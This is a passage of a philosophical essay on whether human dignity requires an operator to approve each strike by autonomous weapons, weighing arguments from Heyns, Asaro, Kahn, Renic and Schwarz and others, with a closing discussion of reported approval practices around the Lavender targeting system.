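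Requiring only that a human make the decision behind an attack would rule out hardly any weapons. According to a critique of the dignity argument on the national security site Lawfare, future weapons will probably still require a human to make a qualitative decision to deploy them. The critique mentions the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can potentially select and engage targets on its own.

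Purves and Jenkins later looked for the missing relation in a "martial contract" between human combatants. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker argue that one source of people's aversion to these weapons is that using them disrespects the targets by violating this contract. A contract could contain a term about distance. But if the contract only allows human combatants to kill each other and forbids machines to kill them, we again have to ask whether the munition or the commander killed the mortar crew.

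### Value, rank and rights

Pop, a philosopher who was then a Swiss diplomat but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that dignity can distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. She considers two meanings of the word. The first is an intrinsic value that comes from our ability to make our own choices. Any weapon that kills people against their will violates dignity in this sense, a rifle as much as an autonomous drone. The second is a high rank. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that modern societies extend to everyone the respect that nobles used to receive, and on such a view it might be an insult to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop objects that dying from a virus would then also be an indignity, and that somebody would have to explain why an intelligent machine must rank below us. She recommends dropping the word from the debate until people agree on its meaning.

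If dignity is the value Pop describes, the level of approval makes no difference, because the men in the pit lose their capacity for choice whether or not an operator approved the strike. Johnson and Axinn could reply that she has changed the subject. They oppose treating a rational being as an object, whereas she asks whether a weapon harms a person's ability to choose. Sparrow's example of the corpse shows that one can happen without the other, since soldiers can treat a corpse with contempt even though it has no ability to choose left to harm.

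Her point about viruses can also be answered, because dignity is usually a claim about how people treat one another, and nobody sends an ordinary virus. Somebody who released one deliberately might well insult the victims. But this answer makes the sender responsible for the insult, and the commander who sends the munitions has the same rank, as a person, as the soldiers they kill. It is then hard to explain why rank requires more than a human order at some level.

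The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of basic individual rights. In a passage that Lim quotes, he accepts that machines cannot comprehend the value of human life, but writes that this is "a matter of indifference" to people whom a manned bomber would otherwise threaten. The crew under the camouflage net would not know whether anyone had approved the munition diving at them, so if only their own experience matters, dignity does not require anyone to approve the strike.

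Lim suspects that some humiliations are objective. In the film *The Truman Show*, the producers humiliate the hero even though he doesn't feel humiliated, because he doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, gives the more ordinary example of a person who never finds out that their partner is unfaithful. These examples show that someone can wrong us without our noticing, but not that omitting an approval is such a wrong. The producers deceive Truman and the unfaithful partner breaks a promise, and we would need to know what the commander does to the mortar crew that is comparable.

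Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes the set of rights associated with dignity as dynamic and says that people usually extend it in response to new threats, including technological ones. Someone could therefore propose adding a right to a human decision, as Heyns in effect does, but they would have to argue for it because the established set does not include it.

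### The responsible combatant

Whether a weapon respects dignity can also be judged solely by how it behaves. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, proposes a basic standard for actions in a just war. An action must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from non-combatants, avoid targeting non-combatants and minimise incidental harm to them. An autonomous weapon meets the standard if it is "functionally isomorphic" to a responsible combatant, meaning that it acts as such a combatant would, whatever happens inside it. Kahn is writing about weapons without meaningful human control, and his standard does not require a human to approve classes of target or individual strikes.

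He supports it with three cases about an officer, Gamma, who has to capture a position in a just war. In the first, Gamma believes that the only available soldiers would attack civilians, while a very advanced autonomous weapon would distinguish civilians from fighters with high accuracy. Kahn thinks dignity permits Gamma to use the weapon. In the second, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of non-combatants, and he thinks dignity then requires Gamma to use the weapon. In the third, Gamma has a well-disciplined company available, but the weapon is even more accurate. Kahn again concludes that Gamma must use the weapon, unless other reasons count against it. He acknowledged in 2022 that such weapons did not yet exist.

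Kahn partly anticipates the complaint that the cases are about civilians, whereas the dignity objection is about the soldiers whom the weapon kills. He compares sending an autonomous weapon against people to sending a robot to exterminate vermin in a derelict building, and grants for the sake of argument that sending the weapon expresses contempt. But he regards this as a violation of "non-basic" dignity, because the contempt does not itself damage anyone's ability to live a self-directed life. He gives priority to "basic" dignity, which is more likely to be violated by failing to protect civilians.

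This priority does not apply in the mortar case, however, because the civilians have all left and launching the munitions without individual approval saves no one. If using them expresses contempt, that is the only violation of dignity involved, and Kahn says such contempt would make using autonomous weapons impermissible in many situations. So his basic standard requires no human approval, but his whole account might still require the commander to have an operator approve each strike whenever she can do so without endangering civilians.

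Johnson and Axinn (2014) would reject the standard because it judges morality by behaviour. In *Acting vs. being moral*, they argue that a robot may do things that would count as moral if a human did them, but is only imitating its creators or following instructions. They think the process of reaching an answer to a moral question matters more than the answer itself. This is a good reason not to call the munition moral, but it doesn't settle when the process must take place. A commander who thinks hard about the mortar crews before launch has gone through such a process.

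### Whether the decider must be conscious

Haiden thinks that violence by non-conscious things against conscious ones is what disturbs people. A sophisticated weapon might set itself complex goals and try hard to preserve human life, even if that meant its own destruction. It would take human life into account, perhaps more than an exhausted soldier does, but it would feel nothing and could not appreciate that the man against the wall of the pit has his own view of his life. Haiden draws on the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, for whom respecting others means recognising that they are more than background characters in our story.

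He quotes a related objection by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who locate the affront to dignity in the process of targeting and not in its physical effects. They argue that autonomous weapons reclassify a person as something to process statistically, which they call "computational objectification". This objection seems to go further than a case for individual approval needs, because it also applies to strikes that a person approves. When a munition sends an operator a picture of a pit and waits for her answer, software has already classified the men in it, and her approval adds a conscious decision without removing that classification.

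Haiden concludes that non-conscious violence does not necessarily violate dignity. One worry is that people who use non-conscious weapons will come to think of their enemies as vermin. He calls this speculative, and suggests that requiring them to count and justify the deaths would help prevent it. He has more sympathy for the idea that using the weapons expresses disrespect. If a newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert, it seems to wrong the pianist, even if the critic works earnestly. But the pianist may be glad of a widely read review, and Haiden infers that what an act expresses depends on which aspect of it we focus on.

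His example also helps with the level of approval. The editor who sent the critic may love music, but the pianist is still slighted, because the critic judges the concert. If a munition is like the critic, it isn't enough for a conscious commander to have launched it. If the editor instead sends only a microphone and listens from home, nobody has slighted the pianist. A munition that matches sensor readings to the commander's description is more like the microphone, at least if her description determines who counts as a target. One that works out for itself whom to kill in order to stop the shelling is more like the critic.

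Haiden himself observes that the people who launch autonomous weapons can still be moral agents, as distant generals and politicians are today. If deciding to launch is enough, then approving a mission satisfies the demand for a conscious decider. The demand also gives humans no special role, because a conscious machine could meet it without human approval.

### The minimum for the mortar crews

Suppose the commander treats the munitions as her tools and asks how much she must approve. Pop's account of dignity as value, Birnbacher's test of what the victims experience, and Kahn's basic standard give her no reason to approve anything more than the mission, or even the mission itself. A human order at any level can meet Haiden's demand for a conscious decider, but Nagel's principle favours an order that at least specifies the kind of soldier who will die.

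Someone who argues that a human must approve each target because soldiers are persons and not things would have to believe that the munition is the real killer, or that launching it expresses contempt. Sparrow doubts that a weapon without agency can be the real killer, and he accepts that launching one could stop expressing contempt as people's attitudes change.

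## Dignity as a right to a human decision in one's own case

A prisoner facing execution can demand that the state regard him as a person, and also that somebody look at his case before deciding that he should die. Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns think that people in war have a similar claim. On their view, a human being has to consider the mortar crews' actual circumstances when deciding whether to kill them. It isn't enough for a commander to think of them only as whoever fits a description. This version of the dignity objection seems the most likely to fix a level of approval, because "in one's own case" sounds like a demand for individual approval.

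### Asaro on delegating the authority to kill

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, asks who can hold the authority to kill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person is arbitrary, and so illegitimate, unless someone has considered whether it is justified in the circumstances.
2. Anyone with the authority to kill therefore has a duty to consider this.
3. A person may pass the authority on only to someone who can also take on the duty.
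4. An automated process cannot take on a duty, because it is not a responsible agent.
5. So nobody may pass the authority to kill to an automated process.

Armies delegate all the time. A general can leave the decision whether to attack a village to a colonel, who can leave it to a lieutenant. Asaro accepts this because a responsible human receives both the authority and the duty at each step, and the superior must still supervise. But the delegation has to end with the last human in the chain.

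Asaro holds that even an automated process that measurably outperforms people needs human review before it initiates lethal force. If software could tell soldiers from civilians better than any soldier can, he would have it advise the soldier. Kahn's officer Gamma could then have both the weapon's accuracy and a human decision, as long as the weapon could hold fire until a person decided.

Asaro supports the argument with a comparison to courts. He understands due process as the right to question the rules, and whether they suit a particular circumstance, by appealing to another person's understanding. A program that applied the rules without error would not satisfy this right, because nobody would be asking whether the rules ought to apply in that circumstance. He similarly thinks the rule of distinction requires soldiers to sort fighters from civilians and also to think about the lives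 that their force may end.

Asaro requires a human to make an informed and considered decision "in each and every use of force", and he counts a weapon as autonomous if it automates either the choice of target or the engagement. Twelve strikes on mortar pits would therefore take twelve decisions, though he does not ask for a separate decision about each of the three men in a pit. He also requires the person deciding to have training, information and enough time to deliberate, and to be accountable for the result. Someone who presses a button for each target as a list scrolls past may, he says, be no better than an automaton.

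His argument supports this level less clearly, because it is uncertain what the commander delegates when she launches the munitions. If she instead sent a rifleman into the fields with orders to shoot anyone working a mortar, she would be giving him authority that he might misuse or decline to use, and relying on his judgment, which a munition lacks. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, quoted in *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023), says that autonomous weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed. If he is right, the commander kept all her authority and used it when she approved the target class.

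Asaro could reply that adopting a rule does not complete the decision, since somebody still has to judge whether the rule suits this pit. Under target-class approval nobody makes that judgment, because the munition can't and the commander has never seen the pit. This is a good reply, but it relies on the new claim that deciding about everyone who fits a description does not amount to deciding about each of them, which the ban on delegation does not establish.

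Asaro also expects the drafters of a treaty to debate exemptions for reactive armour, missile defences and "supervisory systems". Exempting the first two would barely weaken his argument, since they mainly destroy incoming weapons. But a treaty that exempted systems whose supervisors can only veto strikes on people would no longer require a human decision in every use of force.

### Heyns on deciding "in advance, in the abstract"

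Heyns turns Asaro's argument into one about the right to life, which forbids "arbitrary" killing. He argues that nobody can delegate a power they do not have, and that no human has the power to kill without deliberating. A killing that nobody deliberated about would therefore be arbitrary, even if the victim is a lawful target.

Heyns also argues that whoever writes the software for an autonomous weapon, or activates a fully autonomous one, decides to kill "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios", and so cannot fully know the circumstances in which the weapon will strike. The commander at the river knows that mortars are shelling the crossing, but she doesn't know that one of the men is sitting against the wall of his pit. In peacetime, human rights law requires police officers to leave a decision to kill until the last possible moment, when nothing else will save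 a life. Heyns admits that the laws of war are less strict, but he thinks urgency still matters in war because only an ongoing emergency can justify war at all.

Heyns uses dignity to explain why deciding in the abstract is wrong. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that everyone is entitled to "equal concern and respect", and Heyns takes this to mean that others must treat each of us as a separate and irreplaceable individual, according to our own full merits. A munition that looks for a few generic features will react the same way to anyone who has them. Taken literally, however, Heyns's principle requires more than individual approval. The operator who sees three men in a pit would have to consider each man's merits, which she has no way of learning.

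### The mandatory death penalty

Heyns compares autonomous weapons to laws that make death the automatic sentence for a crime. He relies on the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 806/1998*, which concerned a man named Thompson. A court in St Vincent and the Grenadines had sentenced him to hang, as the law required for every murderer. In 2000 the committee found that executing him would be arbitrary, because the law based the sentence "solely upon the category of crime", without regard to his circumstances or those of the offence.

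The US Supreme Court's older decision in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) ties the same point to dignity. James Woodson had been drinking heavily when an acquaintance, Luby Waxton, hit him and threatened to kill him unless he joined a robbery. Woodson waited in the car as a lookout while Waxton, according to the prosecution, shot the cashier dead. North Carolina's law required the same death sentence for both men. The Supreme Court overturned the sentences, and its leading opinion objected that the law treated offenders as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

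Target-class approval resembles these laws. A commander who approves strikes on recently fired mortars with soldiers beside them decides in advance that everyone who fits that description will die. One soldier may have volunteered and another may be there because his officers threatened to shoot him, but her order applies to both without exception.

Individual approval can resemble these laws too. Before Woodson received his automatic sentence, a court had examined the evidence against him in particular and found him guilty, but it could not decide that he should live despite his guilt. An operator who only checks that a picture shows a mortar crew is in the same position, because she confirms that these men belong to the category and the strike follows from that. To give them what Woodson lacked, she would need permission to spare a crew that fits the description, and some knowledge of the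 men that might give her a reason to do so.

The committee's decision also bears on the power to cancel a strike. Thompson had a right to seek a pardon, but the committee did not think this adequately protected his right to life. Recalling a munition is like granting a pardon because in both cases the person dies unless somebody intervenes. If the analogy holds, a commander who approves a target class cannot make up for the missing decisions about each person by keeping the power to recall the munitions.

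Five of the sixteen committee members in the case dissented. One of them, Lord Colville, argued that the law of murder already distinguished between cases, because a defendant could plead self-defence, provocation or diminished responsibility. A target description could similarly exclude anyone who is wounded or has his hands up. The leading opinion in *Woodson* also left open whether death could be mandatory for an extremely narrow category, such as murder by a prisoner already serving a life sentence. So even these death penalty cases do not establish that dignity rules out every decision by category.

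More basically, execution is a punishment, imposed on a prisoner by a court that has months to consider what he deserves. Soldiers who kill a mortar crew aren't punishing it. A conscript who fires only because his officers threaten him is still a lawful target, although the same kind of threat was a strong reason to spare Woodson. Heyns acknowledges that decisions in war, unlike those of a court, respond to an emergency, but he finds it disconcerting in both settings for a computer to determine anonymously who lives. Many people would agree, but that reaction doesn't show that soldiers must weigh a target's personal circumstances as a sentencing judge does.

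### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers were about to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court of Germany's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the law down. It held that the state would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects by killing them to save others, even if they were likely to die within minutes anyway. Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because parliament had decided in advance, in a hypothetical case, that a certain category of people could be killed.

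The judgment does not fit this reading well. The minister or a deputy would have had to decide about each aircraft as it approached, so the passengers would have had a human decision in their own case, but the judges still voided the law. They also found that dignity allows the state to shoot down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, although parliament had authorised this just as far in advance and in equally general terms. (They voided this part of the law too, but only because the federal parliament had no power to enact it.) Unlike the passengers, the attackers had created the danger and could end it by turning away or landing, so holding them to the consequences of their own choices treated them as persons.

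Heyns could find better support in what the judges said about uncertainty. They accepted that officials on the ground would usually act on suspicion, under extreme time pressure, while the situation on board could change within seconds. That is a reason to decide late and on good information. But the judges worried about deliberately killing innocent people on poor information. The philosopher Patrick Lin notes in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* that critics of autonomous weapons do not usually accuse them of sacrificing innocent people in this way.

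The mortar crews are more like the hijackers than the passengers, because they are shelling the crossing and could stop. The comparison is loose, since the hijackers were acting unlawfully, which soldiers who fire mortars in a war may not be, and the court was dealing with force outside war. But on the court's reasoning, the target description matters more than the level of approval. "Soldiers beside a mortar that has just fired" picks people out by what they are doing, whereas "any enemy soldier" includes a cook asleep in a lorry. The judges' reasoning about attackers does not justify killing the cook, even if an operator approves the strike individually. It also gives the mortar crews no complaint about target-class approval, at least if the munitions would spare a crew that gave up.

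### What Heyns's own text allows

Heyns writes that somebody must apply their mind and "sign off" on force as necessary, as far as possible, "in this particular case". He also says that this deliberation must happen at some level, but "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". The two statements are consistent, but what they require depends on what counts as a "case".

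If each pit is a case, someone has to approve each strike, and the qualification only means that she does not have to deliberate again before sending a second munition into the same pit. If the whole attack is a case, a commander who has thought about the shelling and approved the target class has done what Heyns asks. His discussion of proportionality favours the wider reading, because there he assesses an attack as a whole, which can include many strikes, and not each engagement within it. His discussion of dignity favours the narrower reading, because there he writes that every decision to use deadly force crosses "a new threshold because of the unique value of each individual life".

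Heyns later allows even less human involvement, suggesting that human control could be meaningful if people only programmed the weapon originally and could override it. The power to override must be real, so a human must have time to decide. This would permit target-class approval with a supervisor, and perhaps mission approval too. But a programmer decides further in advance, and more abstractly, than any commander, so only the override could meet Heyns's demand for deliberation. Even an operator with a full minute to stop each munition may be looking at another screen, so a crew can still die without anyone having thought about them. Heyns cannot accept this arrangement and also rely fully on the death penalty case, in which the chance of a pardon was not enough.

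Heyns's most detailed example supports the opposite conclusion. An important enemy commander is in a building with several civilians and computers that hold his organisation's plans. Flattening the building might be lawful, but a weapon that could go inside, find the commander and attack only him would spare the civilians and the computers. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, partly because a human has identified the specific target, the space is confined and the weapon will strike soon after its release. Asaro would presumably object that the weapon automates the engagement.

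The example does not support requiring individual approval, because nobody approves the strike inside the building. It doesn't support target-class approval either, because a human chose that particular man, not anyone who fits a description. The same is true of Heyns's remark that someone who programs a face into a weapon has already picked the target. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on the ICRAC website, imagines a similar building and two kinds of robot, one that recognises a known individual and one that recognises anyone carrying a weapon. Heyns's reasons fully cover only the first robot. The second might work in the same confined space and strike just as soon, but no human would have identified the people it killed.

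Most of what Heyns says seems to require a human to decide about an actual emergency, close in time and place to the killing, rather than a hypothetical one. This rules out some bases for targeting that the appeal to persons and things left open, such as a minister's standing list of target classes or a year-old description of a mortar crew. In both cases, nobody considered the situation in which the soldiers die. The commander at the river comes closer to meeting the requirement, since she is responding to shelling that is already under way. But Heyns does not say whether two hours and 20 square kilometres are close enough.

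He might still support a rule of individual approval for another reason. He says that controlling each attack may not be the main purpose of meaningful human control, and he worries more about humanity gradually losing control of algorithmic targeting. He would give up a weapon that is acceptable in some cases if the risk of misuse were high enough, and he compares this to banning anti-personnel mines. A government could likewise require individual approval as a precaution against what other commanders might do, without having to show that the commander at the river wronged anybody.

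### Status-based targeting

The laws of war allow soldiers to attack members of the enemy's armed forces because of their status as members, without determining what each person has done. Article 36 notes that the same applies to members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function, whereas civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Nobody may attack people who are wounded, captured or surrendering. Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must sometimes capture an enemy they could kill, but on the usual view the sleeping cook is a lawful target. Heyns accepts that commanders may target categories of people by status or conduct.

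Suppose gunners shell a barracks at night, with no civilians nearby, and kill 36 sleeping soldiers. They know that enemy soldiers sleep in the building they are hitting, but nobody has considered any of the 36 as an individual.

This is a problem for defenders of a right to a human decision. If dignity requires individual consideration, the gunners violated it, and so does a great deal of ordinary artillery fire and bombing. If it doesn't, the soldiers' status was reason enough to kill them, and it is hard to see what more the mortar crews could be owed. The commander at the river arguably did better than the gunners, because her description picks out soldiers who are firing. Patrick Lin adds that we don't ask soldiers to consider the gravity of their actions each time they pull the trigger, and that any moral reflection we do require could happen when people design and deploy the weapon.

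Someone could accept that the gunners violated the dignity of the men in the barracks. This position is consistent, but it turns an objection to autonomous weapons into an objection to most of modern war, and Heyns says that international law is not pacifist. This position would not support individual approval either, because an operator who approves a strike on three soldiers only for being enemy soldiers has given them no more consideration than the gunners gave the men in the barracks.

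Asaro has a more promising answer. He warns against treating what we excuse in people under duress as the standard they should meet. A soldier in a firefight may have no time to think about the man shooting at him, but the people who design and launch an autonomous weapon do have time, and they arrange for nobody to think about its victims. This suggests that attackers owe their enemies as much individual consideration as the circumstances allow, which would also explain why Heyns writes "as far as possible". In the mortar case, the munitions can send back pictures and keep circling, so an operator should approve each strike.

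This is the best argument for individual approval in this group, but it has two problems. First, the gunners at the barracks were not under duress. They could have planned the attack for a week, and the law does not treat them as needing an excuse. As drones become cheaper, the argument would imply that more and more planned shelling of this kind is wrong. Second, if the enemy jams the radio link so that no pictures come back, "as far as possible" might permit the commander to approve only the target class, which Asaro's rule would forbid.

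Maya Brehm's point, made for Article 36, that attackers may spare even a valid target suggests another answer. She cites a duty "to constantly exercise discretion" and considers it unacceptable for attackers to bind that discretion in advance by means of an algorithm. On this view, nobody has to examine a soldier's merits, but somebody must remain free to decide against killing him. The gunners were free to leave the barracks alone until they fired, perhaps a minute before the shells landed. The commander at the river gives up her freedom over some of the crews for almost two hours. (For Heyns, this freedom matters partly because it leaves room for mercy.)

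This answer distinguishes the two cases without condemning status-based targeting, but the difference is one of time. If a munition can search a single orchard for only half a minute, releasing it commits the commander for no longer than firing a shell would. So Brehm's point supports keeping searches short or having a reliable way to recall the munitions, but it does not show that a human must approve every strike.

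### Renic and Schwarz on systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz offer a way out of the difficulty by objecting to only some uses of categories. They accept that armies have always classified their enemies, often by uniform, and that much military organisation is systematic without being wrong. They object to what they call "intensified systematization", in which calculating, classifying and optimising for killing become paramount. Categories then hide differences between people, including differences that affect whether it is just to kill them.

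Renic and Schwarz draw on history to show how this happens. In the Second Boer War, British forces hunted guerrillas in drives organised like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and cleared women and children from the land. In Vietnam, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara ran the war by statistics, and his military measured success by counting bodies. Anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes could be taken for an enemy. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons reproduce some of the same process, but they describe a spectrum and do not equate these weapons with the two campaigns, still less with the genocides they also discuss.

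They argue that machine learning makes the problem worse. Engineers train a neural network on labelled pictures until it associates certain patterns with the label "enemy". When the network processes an image of a person, it outputs a confidence score for that label. He may die because of a statistical resemblance that has little to do with who he is, what he is doing or what he intends. This is the "computational objectification" that they regard as the affront to dignity.

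This answers the challenge about the barracks better than a demand to consider every soldier individually. A uniform is closely connected to the reason the law allows an attack on its wearer, whereas being a man of a certain age on a certain road is not. Renic and Schwarz say their objection applies especially to counterterrorism and urban fighting, where a weapon would have to do much more than recognise uniformed soldiers. By the same reasoning, the objection should be weaker in the mortar case, where there are no civilians and the description identifies soldiers by what they are doing.

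Even there, their account of machine learning raises a doubt about target-class approval. The commander approves a description in words, but the munition applies a pattern derived from training images. If she doesn't know where the two differ, she may not know what class she has approved. The doubt doesn't arise in the mortar case because we have assumed that the munitions never mistake anything else for a mortar crew. In a real case, better testing or a simpler sensor might resolve the doubt without anyone approving each strike.

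Requiring a human to approve each killing might not protect dignity, because that person can still treat the victims as entries in a category. American soldiers in Vietnam chose whom to shoot. Humans also controlled the strikes in the American drone programme, where an intelligence source said that a hunted person became "just a 'selector' to an analyst". Renic and Schwarz admit that people constantly fall short of the standard they want, but they argue that humans can at least recognise when they should relent, whereas autonomous weapons cannot.

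This capacity can help a particular mortar crew only if somebody is able to use it when a munition finds them. That favours having a person approve each strike, or a supervisor with plenty of time, over launching the munitions and leaving them to search. But Renic and Schwarz doubt that an operator with only seconds to act on a computer's recommendation can use it either. Suppose one operator approves forty strikes a day on men whom software has flagged as probable militants, while a commander releases a single munition to search for half a minute over an orchard where mortars are firing. Renic and Schwarz would presumably object to both, but most of their reasons apply more strongly to the operator, even though only she approves each strike.

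## Dignity as the chance of mercy and the agency of those who kill

In December 1943 Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot, had the chance to shoot down a damaged Allied bomber. Doing so would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Instead he escorted the bomber to safety, to keep other German aircraft from firing on it. Heyns uses the case to show that autonomous weapons would remove a human barrier to killing. At present the law has to permit an attack, and a human being also has to find it warranted. Someone who could lawfully kill may think "It's lawful, but it's awful" and hold back.

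Heyns finds two kinds of indignity in autonomous targeting. Victims lose any hope of mercy, and attackers lose the chance to make a moral choice about killing. A rule that protects the victims' hope may do little to protect the attackers' choice, and vice versa.

### The chance that someone holds back

Nobody has a right to mercy, because sparing someone who had a right to it would be giving him his due. If an operator looks at a mortar pit and approves the strike, the mortar crew cannot complain that she was merciless. They could complain only if nobody was in a position to spare them. Heyns admits that people under attack often have no real chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity, but he thinks it matters that war has not yet ruled out all hope of doing so.

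A chance of mercy seems to require a human who can refrain at about the time of the strike. Whoever sent Stigler up had presumably approved enemy aircraft as a class of targets, which included the bomber. It survived because Stigler, the last person in the chain, could still decide not to shoot. By the same reasoning, approving a mission or a class of targets gives the mortar crews a chance of mercy only if somebody can call the munitions off.

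Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) have developed this idea furthest in *Programmed to Obey*. They count human control as meaningful if an operator can intervene in the targeting decision at some point while the weapon is engaging its target. Approving each target or having a veto would be enough, but deciding to deploy the weapon would not.

But a veto is worth less to the crew than individual approval. Shany and Shereshevsky use an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed man jumped out of an enemy trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this man was visibly a fellow creature, and "you don't feel like shooting at him".

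Orwell was only reluctant to kill the man and had not resolved to save him. Reluctance was enough to spare him, because he would die only if somebody fired. It would also be enough under individual approval, because the weapon does not attack the mortar crew unless the operator approves. If she had only a veto, she would have to act on her unease before the munition arrived.

When George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War, he was free to refuse, and he could also see that the man was holding up his trousers as he ran, which made him want to. According to Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the people whom drone operators target appear as "little more than moving smudges" on a screen. If an operator can refuse a strike but sees nothing that might make her want to, there is very little chance that the crew will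 show mercy.

Whether hope itself matters is less clear, since the crew in the pit cannot tell whether anyone approved the strike. Heller quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that a human killer may be worse for the victim, because the victim has the added anguish of knowing that this person could take pity on him and will not. Heyns could answer that everyone who may one day be a target has a hope of mercy, which depends on what kinds of weapons they know are in use. But then an army could preserve its enemies' hope by falsely announcing that an operator approves every strike. If that would not be good enough, victims need an actual chance of being spared, whether or not they know about it.

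### Mercy by rule and mercy by lottery

A commander can build some restraint into her order, for example by programming the munitions not to attack any crew that is walking away from its mortar. Soldiers who walk away without surrendering are usually still lawful targets, so this rule is stricter than the law, and it might spare more people than an operator's passing reluctance would. But it covers only the cases she thought of beforehand, and nobody would have thought to include an exception for men holding up their trousers.

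Shany and Shereshevsky concede that weapons that imitate human restraint would weaken part of their argument. But they doubt that such weapons would restore human choice, because the restraint would itself follow a script.

A lottery would be even easier to arrange. The munitions could spare one mortar pit in ten at random. Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility that a soldier will spare someone out of "sheer whim", so they cannot object that the lottery spares people for no good reason. One in ten might also be no worse than the odds of mercy from a soldier. Heller cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that about 90% of soldiers shoot at the enemy during combat, and the rest presumably include many who were frightened or had nobody in their sights. Yet few people would think that the lottery had restored the crews' dignity. On this view, the crews still lack a person who could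 choose to spare them, whatever their chance of survival.

### The choice of those who kill

Heyns thinks that autonomous weapons may also violate the dignity of people on the side that uses them, because the weapons kill in their name. For him, dignity includes being a moral agent, someone who makes moral choices and is responsible for the results. Shany and Shereshevsky connect this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's ideal of personal autonomy, in which people partly shape their own lives through successive decisions. They also quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who says that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target".

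However, a choice can be ours even if we can't change it afterwards. Someone who makes a will decides what happens to her house, although the will takes effect only when she can no longer change her mind. Similarly, the commander at the river might think carefully about using the munitions to stop the shelling, find out what they are likely to strike, and accept that she will have to answer for the deaths. It would be strange to say that she made no moral choice because she could not recall the munitions afterwards.

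A well-considered mission order can therefore satisfy the demand for agency, but only if the person giving it understands what she may be authorising. If it never occurred to her that the system might strike the truck drivers, she may be to blame for not asking, but she did not choose to kill them. She can prevent such surprises by specifying the target class, or by learning in advance which kinds of target the system might pick and being willing to have it strike any of them.

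Shany and Shereshevsky would not accept this, because they want the choice to stay open until the weapon engages. Like Brehm, they stress that attackers may always spare a lawful target. They fear that if weapons strike every lawful target they find, attackers who would have used force selectively could end up using as much as the law allows. This is a good reason to worry about broad orders. But a commander can also show restraint when she writes the order, for example by sending four munitions instead of twelve, or by limiting the targets to crews that are firing. The law leaves the choice to the attackers, and it is not obvious why they must keep it open after launch.

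They also say that autonomous weapons make outcomes predetermined. In one sense this is wrong, since nobody at the river knows which crews the munitions will find, and Heyns complains that such weapons are unpredictable. They presumably mean that no person can change what will happen after launch. That is a serious loss for the crew in the pit, but less of one for a commander who has already decided what she is prepared to do.

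Some critics also want killing to weigh on somebody's mind. Heller quotes two, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who object to armies "outsourcing moral costs". He replies that whoever programs or activates the weapon can feel that weight, and that people who kill by remote control do not always feel it. One drone pilot said the work was "like a video game". So this demand does not reliably favour individual approval either.

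The ordinary citizens in whose name an army kills never approve its strikes. They elect governments, argue about wars and perhaps influence the rules their armies follow. If their agency is at stake, a published list of the kinds of target that autonomous weapons may strike could do more to protect it than twelve approvals by an operator they will never hear about. Heyns's objection to deciding in advance counts against such a list, so his concern for citizens and his concern for victims may require different things.

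### Twenty seconds per target

If mercy requires someone who can refrain, having an operator approve every strike may not be enough, because the operator may have little chance to refuse any of them.

The best-known example is Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify people to kill. Fortune (2024) reported that before the attacks of 7 October 2023, the army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender. An extract in Longreads (2024) reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects and that officers could adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why each person was on them. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described spending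 about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

The army disputes this picture. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant definitions under international law. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" in *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a later Washington Post investigation. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders demanded before a strike. The 20-second figure comes from one person's account of their own practice.

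Still, one person could meet the rule's requirement that a human approve every strike while spending 20 seconds on each. At that rate, the person could approve 180 targets an hour, and the twelve mortar pits would take four minutes.

The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer reflects better on the officers but offers little more support for individual approval. If the deciding factor was how much certainty commanders required, then the most important human decision was a general one about whom to count as a target. The people who approved each strike were applying a policy that somebody else had set, and the process would resemble target-class approval with a signature added for each name.

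More time would not necessarily have helped. Orwell probably had only a few seconds to decide whether to shoot the man with the trousers, but he was looking at the man. An officer checking whether a man is the one named on a list is looking for a mistake in the list. He could spend an hour on this and never come across anything that might move him to spare someone who was correctly listed.

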